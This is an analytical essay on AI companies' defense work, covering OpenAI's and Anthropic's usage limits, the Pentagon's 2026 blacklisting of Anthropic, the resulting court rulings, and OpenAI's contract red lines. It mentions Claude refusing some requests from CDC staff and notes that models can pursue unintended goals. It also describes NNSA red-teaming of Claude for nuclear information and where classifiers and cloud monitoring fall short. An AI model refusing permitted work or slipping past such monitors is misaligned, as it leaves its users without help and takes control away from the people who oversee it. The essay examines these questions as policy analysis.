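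Many people think the directive is stricter than it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says it does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in Pentagon policy. Yet the Pentagon told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The misunderstanding may have discouraged some developers from proposing autonomous weapons they could have built.

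The senior review goes beyond what the law requires, so it could be a constraint. Outsiders can't tell whether it is, because the Pentagon would not say in 2023 whether any weapon had gone through it (DefenseScoop, 2023). It would be an achievement for Scharre and Horowitz if the review had delayed or improved a dangerous weapon, but it would have changed very little if no weapon had ever gone through it.

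The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

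A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to American troops being killed by their own side's weapons. Accidents might also lead allies to close their bases or airspace to American forces, and an enemy could try to cause such accidents. He was appealing to concerns the Pentagon already had, as the Navy investigators did when they warned that coercion would ruin prosecutions.

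Some members of Congress want to write the rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the military record how it selected targets and log failures and near misses. The text came largely from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In late October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, was still pressing Congress to include strong limits in the final bill.

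### OpenAI and Anthropic open the door

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it removed those words from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. A spokesperson said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as work with a Pentagon research agency on protecting open-source software from attack. The old wording had left it unclear whether OpenAI could do such work. The spokesperson's argument was that some defense work is harmless or useful, and it did not depend on OpenAI influencing anyone.

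In December 2024 OpenAI went further and agreed to help Anduril build systems that detect and shoot down drones. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the partnership would protect American military personnel, which is an argument from national defense. He also said it would help national security officials "understand and responsibly use this technology". That is closer to McFate's version of the seat-at-the-table argument for the Human Terrain System, which held that experts reduce harm by teaching an agency what it doesn't know.

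Anthropic had more reputation to lose, because former OpenAI employees had founded it in 2021 with AI safety as its stated purpose. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its Claude models for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. It gave the example of warning in advance of military activities, "opening a window for diplomacy". It kept its bans on using Claude for weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking.

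That November, Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude through their secure systems to American intelligence and defense agencies. It said it was bringing "responsible AI solutions" to classified work. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had just made the national defense argument at length in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay urging democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI over authoritarian rivals. In December he told the *Financial Times* that refusing all defense work made no sense, that building anything the military wanted was just as crazy, and that Anthropic was looking for a middle ground.

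The two arguments are hard to combine in a negotiation. The seat-at-the-table argument depends on a believable threat to leave, but a company that thinks democracies may fall behind will find it hard to withdraw its best model, and Pentagon officials who have read its public statements know this. The national defense argument also changes how to weigh the good of taking part against the harm. The psychologists' skill counted as a possible harm, but Amodei would count much of what Claude adds to American intelligence as a benefit, even if Anthropic won no limits.

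### The contracts of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had received one of the same size in June. The companies were to build prototypes, including AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

Anthropic again gave both kinds of reason. It promised to help the Pentagon adopt AI responsibly and to anticipate how adversaries might use it. It also said democracies had to keep their technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse.

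The Trump administration originally accepted Anthropic's restrictions on how the government could use Claude, according to Rosen's article *Expert Comment* for the University of Oxford. Among the companies' early defense deals, this is the best evidence that taking part lets them set limits. Anthropic had written the restrictions itself, and some were stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review. Anthropic could also threaten to leave, because its model was on classified networks before those of its main competitors.

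But nothing made public in 2025 showed the limits stopping a use that the Pentagon wanted. Officials could accept the limits without giving up much while they were still experimenting. Anthropic could also see only part of what happened on classified systems that other organizations ran. The terms lasted about six months before the Pentagon ordered its officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts.

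### A safeguard against nuclear misuse

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) produced a clearer result. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring them. Anthropic wanted Claude to explain reactors to students without helping anyone build a bomb. But the government keeps the most dangerous knowledge secret, so the company's engineers could not know exactly which answers to block. Anthropic said the information is so sensitive that the risks are hard to assess "for a private company acting alone" (quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025).

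In April 2024 NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude. They worked in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how Anthropic and the NNSA divided the work. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, so the engineers presumably knew what to look for without seeing the secrets behind it. Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts to avoid using real people's conversations. NNSA staff then checked its judgments, and 96 percent were correct. That leaves roughly a dozen mistakes, and real users may phrase their questions in ways the testers did not expect.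 FedScoop notes that the classifier can also flag innocent conversations.

By August 2025 the classifier was running on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic reported good early results with real conversations. The company planned to share the approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry group. An outsider could not have built the same classifier, because only the government could say which questions were dangerous.

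Anthropic and the NNSA cooperated easily because they wanted the same thing. Anthropic would be ruined if a terrorist used Claude to build a nuclear weapon, and preventing that is part of the NNSA's job. The classifier restricts members of the public, so the NNSA did not have to give up anything it wanted to do. Similarly, the archaeologists' lists of ancient sites helped the Pentagon avoid damage it did not want to cause. The classifier is a useful safeguard, but it gives little evidence about whether Anthropic could stop the Pentagon from doing something the Pentagon wanted to do.

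Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubted that the nuclear tests proved much. She told *WIRED* that a model that had never learned sensitive nuclear information would reveal none, whether or not the testers had asked the right questions. She also disliked giving largely unregulated companies access to such secrets. Anthropic replied that its safety work is meant to deal with risks before they become real. That is a good reason to build the classifier early, but it does not address her point about the tests.

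### Lending safety's good name

Khlaaf also criticized the industry's idea of safety more broadly. She wrote *Mind the Gap* (2024) with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize the protest against Maven. The paper argued that the debate over AI and national security focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Militaries were already using AI for surveillance and to choose targets, where its errors could kill civilians. A company can therefore earn a reputation for safety by preventing one kind of harm while its products contribute to another.

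The AI researcher Timnit Gebru made a similar point about Anthropic's deal with Palantir, mocking the company's professed concern about existential risks to humanity. At OpenAI, some employees objected to the Anduril partnership on internal message boards. They doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology's use to defense against drones, and thought the company was downplaying the implications of working with a weapons maker.

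The companies' supporters have several answers. OpenAI's leaders told employees that the work was limited to defensive systems, and that authoritarian countries' militaries would use AI whatever OpenAI did. Anthropic could point to the uses it still banned. Agencies were going to buy AI from someone, and a supplier that knows how its models fail can warn them against relying on those models too much. Even Khlaaf and her coauthors should give this last answer some weight, because they thought such models were too unreliable for targeting.

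The Pentagon's choice of contractors suggests that it valued a reputation for safety less in 2025 than it had valued the psychologists' approval in 2006. It offered contracts of the same size to four companies, including xAI, which had a much weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic. The week before, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. The offer to xAI weakens the charge that the Pentagon needed Anthropic as a cover, but the four contracts also meant that officials had three other suppliers to turn to if Anthropic's limits became inconvenient.

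## 2026: Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's response

The Pentagon began pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions in the fall of 2025, months after awarding the company its contract. Officials planned to put Claude on a department platform called GenAI.mil and told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself would choose and attack targets.

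Much of the public evidence about the dispute comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in August, describes the negotiations using emails, internal memos and sworn statements. The two sides agreed on most of these facts but disagreed about what they meant.

### From the directive to the ban

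On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The instruction appeared in the Pentagon's new AI strategy, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been trading emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, since early December. On January 15 Amodei explained the two limits in detail. He wrote that they came from what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

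Amodei also argued, in a January essay and a *New York Times* interview on February 12, that democracies need firm limits on their own use of AI. By then journalists were reporting on the negotiations, and both men complained about the "noise".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut Claude out of defense systems. That label is an official finding that a supplier endangers national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defense requires, to obtain Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat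 treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed up to six months for agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

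On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6.

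### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not forbid the military from doing what the law allows. Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how the country fights, and the military has to obey the laws they make, so a supplier's further limits are rules that no voter or legislator approved. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives".

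This argument does not depend on the Pentagon wanting to do what Anthropic had forbidden. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but it objected to letting a supplier decide. People who distrust the military may like Anthropic's limits, but another company could use the same kind of contract to stop the Pentagon from defending an ally the company's owner disliked.

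The limits also posed a practical problem, because someone has to interpret a phrase such as "mass surveillance". Suppose analysts are hunting for a foreign agent and want Claude to search the travel records of everyone who passed through an airport that week. They and Anthropic might disagree about whether the contract allows it, with no time to argue. Michael said Anthropic's negotiators had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He described this as an "approval role" in military operations.

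Michael also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned the military's use of Claude in an operation. The executive's exact concern is not public. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it. A commander could still reasonably want to know in advance whether a supplier might object.

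### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepted part of the argument about authority. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. By January its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The company had separate reasons for the two limits it kept.

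Anthropic based its limit on weapons on reliability, saying Claude could not yet do this work safely. Language models sometimes misjudge a situation or pursue goals their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when they act without supervision. Nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong house the way an analyst can correct a mistake in a report. Because Anthropic objected to the current technology, the limit might have become unnecessary as models improved.

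Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing laws. For example, an official may lawfully read one person's public posts. Lawmakers had little reason to forbid reading everyone's, because no agency had the staff to do it. A model could read them all and compile a file on each person. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

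Anthropic had a stronger claim to expertise on weapons than on surveillance. A company that trains and tests a model knows more than most customers about how the model fails, but it has no comparable expertise in balancing privacy against security. Still, a company doesn't need expertise to refuse to sell something for a purpose it thinks wrong, and Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict the values its founders had built it on.

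### Why neither side trusted the other's assurances

Each side thought the other already had adequate protection.

| Assurance | Why the other side found it inadequate |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon will use Claude only in lawful ways | Existing law does not deal with what AI can do in surveillance, and Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons even where they are legal |
| Anthropic can grant exceptions to its limits | Officials might have to wait for a company's permission during an operation |
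| Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it | The next version might contain hidden changes |
| Anthropic will help the Pentagon move to another supplier | Claude could remain in products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon |

The Pentagon's assurance of lawful use is weakest on weapons, because its directive bans no weapon outright and the government can rewrite the directive. The assurance therefore did little to limit what the Pentagon might do with Claude a year later. Still, the Pentagon's own reviewers might have rejected Claude under the directive's tests, for the reasons Anthropic gave.

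The Pentagon's technical fears narrowed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's staff answered that the company has no access to a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from updates.

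At a July hearing, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*, Associated Press). Tests can indeed miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. But this problem applies to every company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other.

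### Who should decide

If elected officials should decide how the country fights, it follows fairly easily that the Pentagon need not buy a product whose terms it dislikes. Lin said so repeatedly, and Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier suggests that he agreed. It is much less clear that the government may punish a supplier for refusing to change its terms. Anthropic had not prevented any official from carrying out a lawful policy with someone else's software.

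The Pentagon's best answer is that only a few companies make the leading models, so a refusal to sell one could work as a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but three days earlier he had told the company that he had many other suppliers. If he did, Anthropic had no veto. His charge would be more convincing against a company whose model was far better than its competitors'.

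The elected government also includes Congress, which could permit or forbid both uses by law and had bills on the subject before it in 2026. Anthropic publicly supports more regulation of AI, so its limits can be seen as a temporary substitute for laws that Congress had not yet passed. In the strongest form of their view, officials could reply that the president may do what Congress has not forbidden, and that a company should not set limits that Congress has not set. The weakness of this argument is that surveillance laws change slowly, while the Pentagon can start using a new model in weeks.

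### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic received two letters on March 4, each relying on a different law, according to the law firm Wiley (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Wiley Connect). Congress passed the older law in 2011 to protect defense systems from attacks through suppliers. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers purchases by federal agencies generally.

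A company challenging a decision under the 2018 law must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the company has 60 days to do so. The older law has no such rule, so Anthropic sued in both the D.C. Circuit and another court on March 9.

| | Older law (2011) | Newer law (2018) |
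|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a defense system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
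| First ruling | March 26: an order blocking all three | April 8: no pause in the exclusion |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin's March 26 order was a preliminary injunction, which stops the government from acting while a case continues. The Pentagon could still switch to another supplier by ordinary means. On August 27, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects.

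Her main evidence was what Trump and Hegseth had written. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for distrusting it. Government lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. That claim was hard to test because the refusal and the public statement came on the same day.

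Lin rejected the government's answer because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years without recording a supply-chain concern, and in that time had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The private talks had also stayed respectful and continued after the ban. She concluded that officials could tolerate the disagreement but wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for airing it. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

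She also found that the designation did not fit the older law, because that law concerns secret sabotage by hostile parties and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael's office had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating with the company, although Pentagon regulations assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth had told Congress that no milder measure would work, but had not discussed any. The government did not try to defend his order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no law authorized it.

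Finally, Lin ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, since nobody had shown that the matter was urgent. Anthropic might then have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could interfere with Claude during an operation. The company lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

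The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, while American forces were at war with Iran, it refused to pause the exclusion. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

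Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). He found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work as intended.

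Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that a restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic had raised the opposite danger, that an unrestricted model might kill the wrong people. Katsas deferred to the president and the defense secretary, "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

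The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI. It also thought prompt notice after the decision, with a fair chance to contest it, was enough. The 2018 law normally requires notice first, but lets an agency delay it for an urgent national security reason.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that she disagreed with the majority about the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She presumably thought Anthropic's conduct fell outside that definition, since she voted against the exclusion.

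### Why the judges disagreed

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential "adversary", and she did not think a supplier became one by insisting on its terms. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". It also uses the word "manipulate", which is broader than "subvert" in the other law and could cover a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks for reasons it considers good.

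The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Katsas thought Claude's past refusals showed that it might not obey. He was probably thinking in part of 2025, when Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the government's public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security customers, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

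Katsas had a point that Lin's ruling does not fully answer. Anthropic cannot access Claude on a classified network, but it trains Claude to follow certain principles before delivery, and Claude keeps that training afterward. Claude could therefore decline a request during an operation without anyone at Anthropic doing anything. But changing the contract would not remove that risk. The government told Lin that it feared hidden changes to the model whatever the contract said, and she concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the ban just by signing. If so, it is hard to see why the Pentagon was still trying to sign a contract with the company on March 4.

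On free speech, the two courts answered slightly different questions. Katsas considered whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for wanting more regulation. Lin focused more on what the company had said about the dispute itself. She also had to consider Trump's and Hegseth's broader bans, which were much harder to explain as ordinary caution about software. For instance, the same ban applied to the National Endowment for the Arts and the Pentagon.

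### The request for another hearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

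In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argued that the majority had relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress said the 2018 law was for. As of November 20, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to rehear a case does not guarantee a different result.

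In the meantime Anthropic had won one case and lost the other, and the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems. Even before the September ruling, Michael insisted that the company was still a supply-chain risk. He said this a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said "We trust Anthropic" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

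### What taking part had gained Anthropic

Anthropic's early work for the Pentagon had let it operate for about two years under limits it wrote itself. Neither the psychologists nor the anthropologists had obtained such terms.

But Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude to do. The version for national security customers recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores either, and the scoring software could not block anything. The limits existed only in a contract. If Anthropic had learned of a breach, it could have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models.

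If officials really had no plans for either use, the limits did not constrain the Pentagon while they lasted. They might have done so later, when models were good enough that a commander would want to use them in those ways, but the Pentagon removed that possibility first.

Hirschman's account of exit and voice would have predicted a better result for Anthropic. The company was willing to leave, and the Pentagon would have missed it, since even Trump's angry order allowed six months to replace Claude. Amodei also avoided Thomson's effectiveness trap, which is giving way on one issue to keep influence for the next. But the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for leaving. It threatened the company with a penalty that reached the rest of its business, whereas it had simply hired other people when psychiatrists and anthropologists refused to help.

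Anthropic estimated that the designation and related bans, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic's defense work had therefore given it and the Pentagon leverage over each other. A company that had never sold to the military would have had fewer defense-related customers to lose.

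The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law when it could have wound down its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing rules. Government lawyers told Lin that those rules would not deal with Claude's presence in other contractors' products. She replied that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memo, and that the ordinary rules already restrict the use of banned subcontractors.

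### Access, publicity and the courts

Anthropic won in Lin's court after the private talks failed, but it is unclear whether publicity and litigation did more for the company than access did. On March 4 Michael thought a contract was close, and Lin found it plausible that officials would have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company. Nobody outside the talks knows whether that deal would have kept both limits. Access might have preserved some version of them, and publicity apparently helped provoke the ban.

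Going public did bring Anthropic allies. Former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google supported it in court. Going public also gave the company its best legal argument, because Lin's main finding was that the government had punished it for speaking out. The retaliation claim would have been much weaker if Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's ban had both been kept quiet.

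The lawsuits protected Anthropic's business. Within three weeks of the company's filing suit, Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, defending Anthropic's right to argue for its limits without being punished for it. But neither court told the Pentagon to accept the two limits in a new contract, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

Anthropic's years of defense work also helped it in court. Lin relied on the clearances the Pentagon had granted, the praise from government customers and the Pentagon's own testing of Claude to show that officials had not really feared sabotage. Michael's friendly email of March 4 also served as evidence of a pretext. A company that had never worked with the Pentagon would have had no such record. The FBI agents' memos from Guantánamo had similarly helped investigators.

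Anthropic's technology may have mattered more than its access, its publicity or its lawyers. In April it announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defense against cyberattacks. Ten days later Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials. News reports around then said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. Officials who wanted Mythos had a reason to deal with Anthropic whatever they thought of its politics. But none of this restored the two limits, and it gave Anthropic influence only as long as its models were worth having.

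Mora and Captain Fishback had each succeeded by taking a complaint to someone with power over the officials concerned. Anthropic likewise took its complaint to the courts, which could limit how the Pentagon treated a supplier. But the courts had no law they could use to forbid the surveillance or the weapons, and only Congress could write one.

CCIA, a technology trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Other suppliers that want to set their own limits must now consider that the Pentagon may treat a firm refusal as a security threat. OpenAI had agreed to its own deal with the Pentagon much earlier, within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

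## 2026: the limits other companies accepted, and what could be seen in wartime

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day President Trump banned Anthropic. It accepted the demand for lawful use that Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third. The next day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American forces struck targets using a system that reportedly ran Claude.

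### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published parts of the contract on February 28. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines". The Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically, as in a "social credit" system that scores citizens on their behavior. OpenAI thought the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

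OpenAI had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It said it went ahead because the military needed strong AI models as potential adversaries adopted them, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company and to try to settle with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

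The contract lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", as Defense Secretary Hegseth had demanded. The value of the exclusions that follow depends on whether they forbid anything the law allows.

### A weapons limit that depends on Pentagon policy

The Pentagon may not use the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because this ban applies only where another rule already requires human control, it adds almost nothing to that rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, so the clause could permit the kind of weapon that OpenAI's red line rules out.

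The third red line has the same weakness. In the contract it covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker". Another sentence, based on the directive, requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which would be unnecessary if the contract banned the use of AI in them.

OpenAI still gave a flat "No" to the question of whether the deal would let the Pentagon use its models to power autonomous weapons. Its main reason was technical. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. A drone that has lost its radio link, for example, cannot use a model running in a data center.

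This is an obstacle for only some weapons. As long as a drone stays connected, a model in a data center could in principle send it instructions. The model could also draw up a list of targets for other software to act on. OpenAI would have to catch those uses through monitoring.

### More words on surveillance

The first version of the contract required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with the main laws on intelligence. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. These terms did not address Amodei's objection that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote those laws.

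On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the company's models for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon agreed that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal information bought from companies.

The clause on bought information is the most valuable in the contract. Data brokers sell records of where people's phones have been, which a model could turn into the kind of personal files that Amodei feared. An agency may be able to buy these records without the warrant it would need to demand them from a phone company, so this clause, unlike the weapons clause, appears to go beyond existing law.

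The new wording also leaves room for argument. If analysts hunting for a foreign agent searched a week of airport travel records, most of the people in those records might be Americans, but an official could say that monitoring them was not deliberate. The wording begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer might read as limiting the ban to what is already illegal, though the sentence about bought data makes that reading harder to defend. In intelligence law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so the clause may not protect a foreign student living in the United States.

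The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Barring the NSA, which intercepts communications, from using a model may protect people better than any definition of surveillance. But the contract language that OpenAI published with the amendment does not include this assurance, and by April the NSA had reportedly begun using another advanced model, Anthropic's Mythos.

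According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. If so, the amendment did not change what officials were doing in March, though it could matter if a later official had different plans.

### Watching from inside the cloud

Anthropic's staff testified that Claude ran on an isolated military system that the company could not reach remotely. OpenAI instead negotiated an arrangement in which it runs the models itself, with technical safeguards it calls a safety stack, including classifiers to detect forbidden uses. It said this would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". OpenAI engineers with security clearances would also work alongside officials, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

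If this works as OpenAI described it, the company can see much more than Anthropic could. But a classifier examines what a user types and what the model answers. If an officer asked for a summary of the movements of 400 phones, the classifier might flag the request but be unable to tell whether the owners were Americans or where the records came from. An engineer with a security clearance could ask the officer, but might be unable to share the answer with colleagues who lack clearances. The psychologists at Guantánamo could also watch the interrogations, but Larry James said in John Leso's defense that Leso had no legal authority to stop one.

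| Safeguard | Does it add to existing law? | Who interprets it first? | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | No | The Pentagon | The "safety and oversight protocols" the clause mentions |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons | Hardly, since it applies where a rule already requires human control | The Pentagon, which also writes the policy | What counts as "independently" |
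| No high-stakes automated decisions | Hardly, for the same reason | The Pentagon | Which decisions it covers |
| No domestic surveillance | Apparently yes, for bought data | The Pentagon, though OpenAI can object | How anyone would establish that monitoring was deliberate |
| Cloud only | Yes | OpenAI, which runs the models | Whether a later contract could allow other devices |
| Safety stack | Yes | OpenAI | Whether the classifiers block a request or only record it |
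| Cleared staff | Yes | Both | How many there are, what they can stop and whom they can tell |

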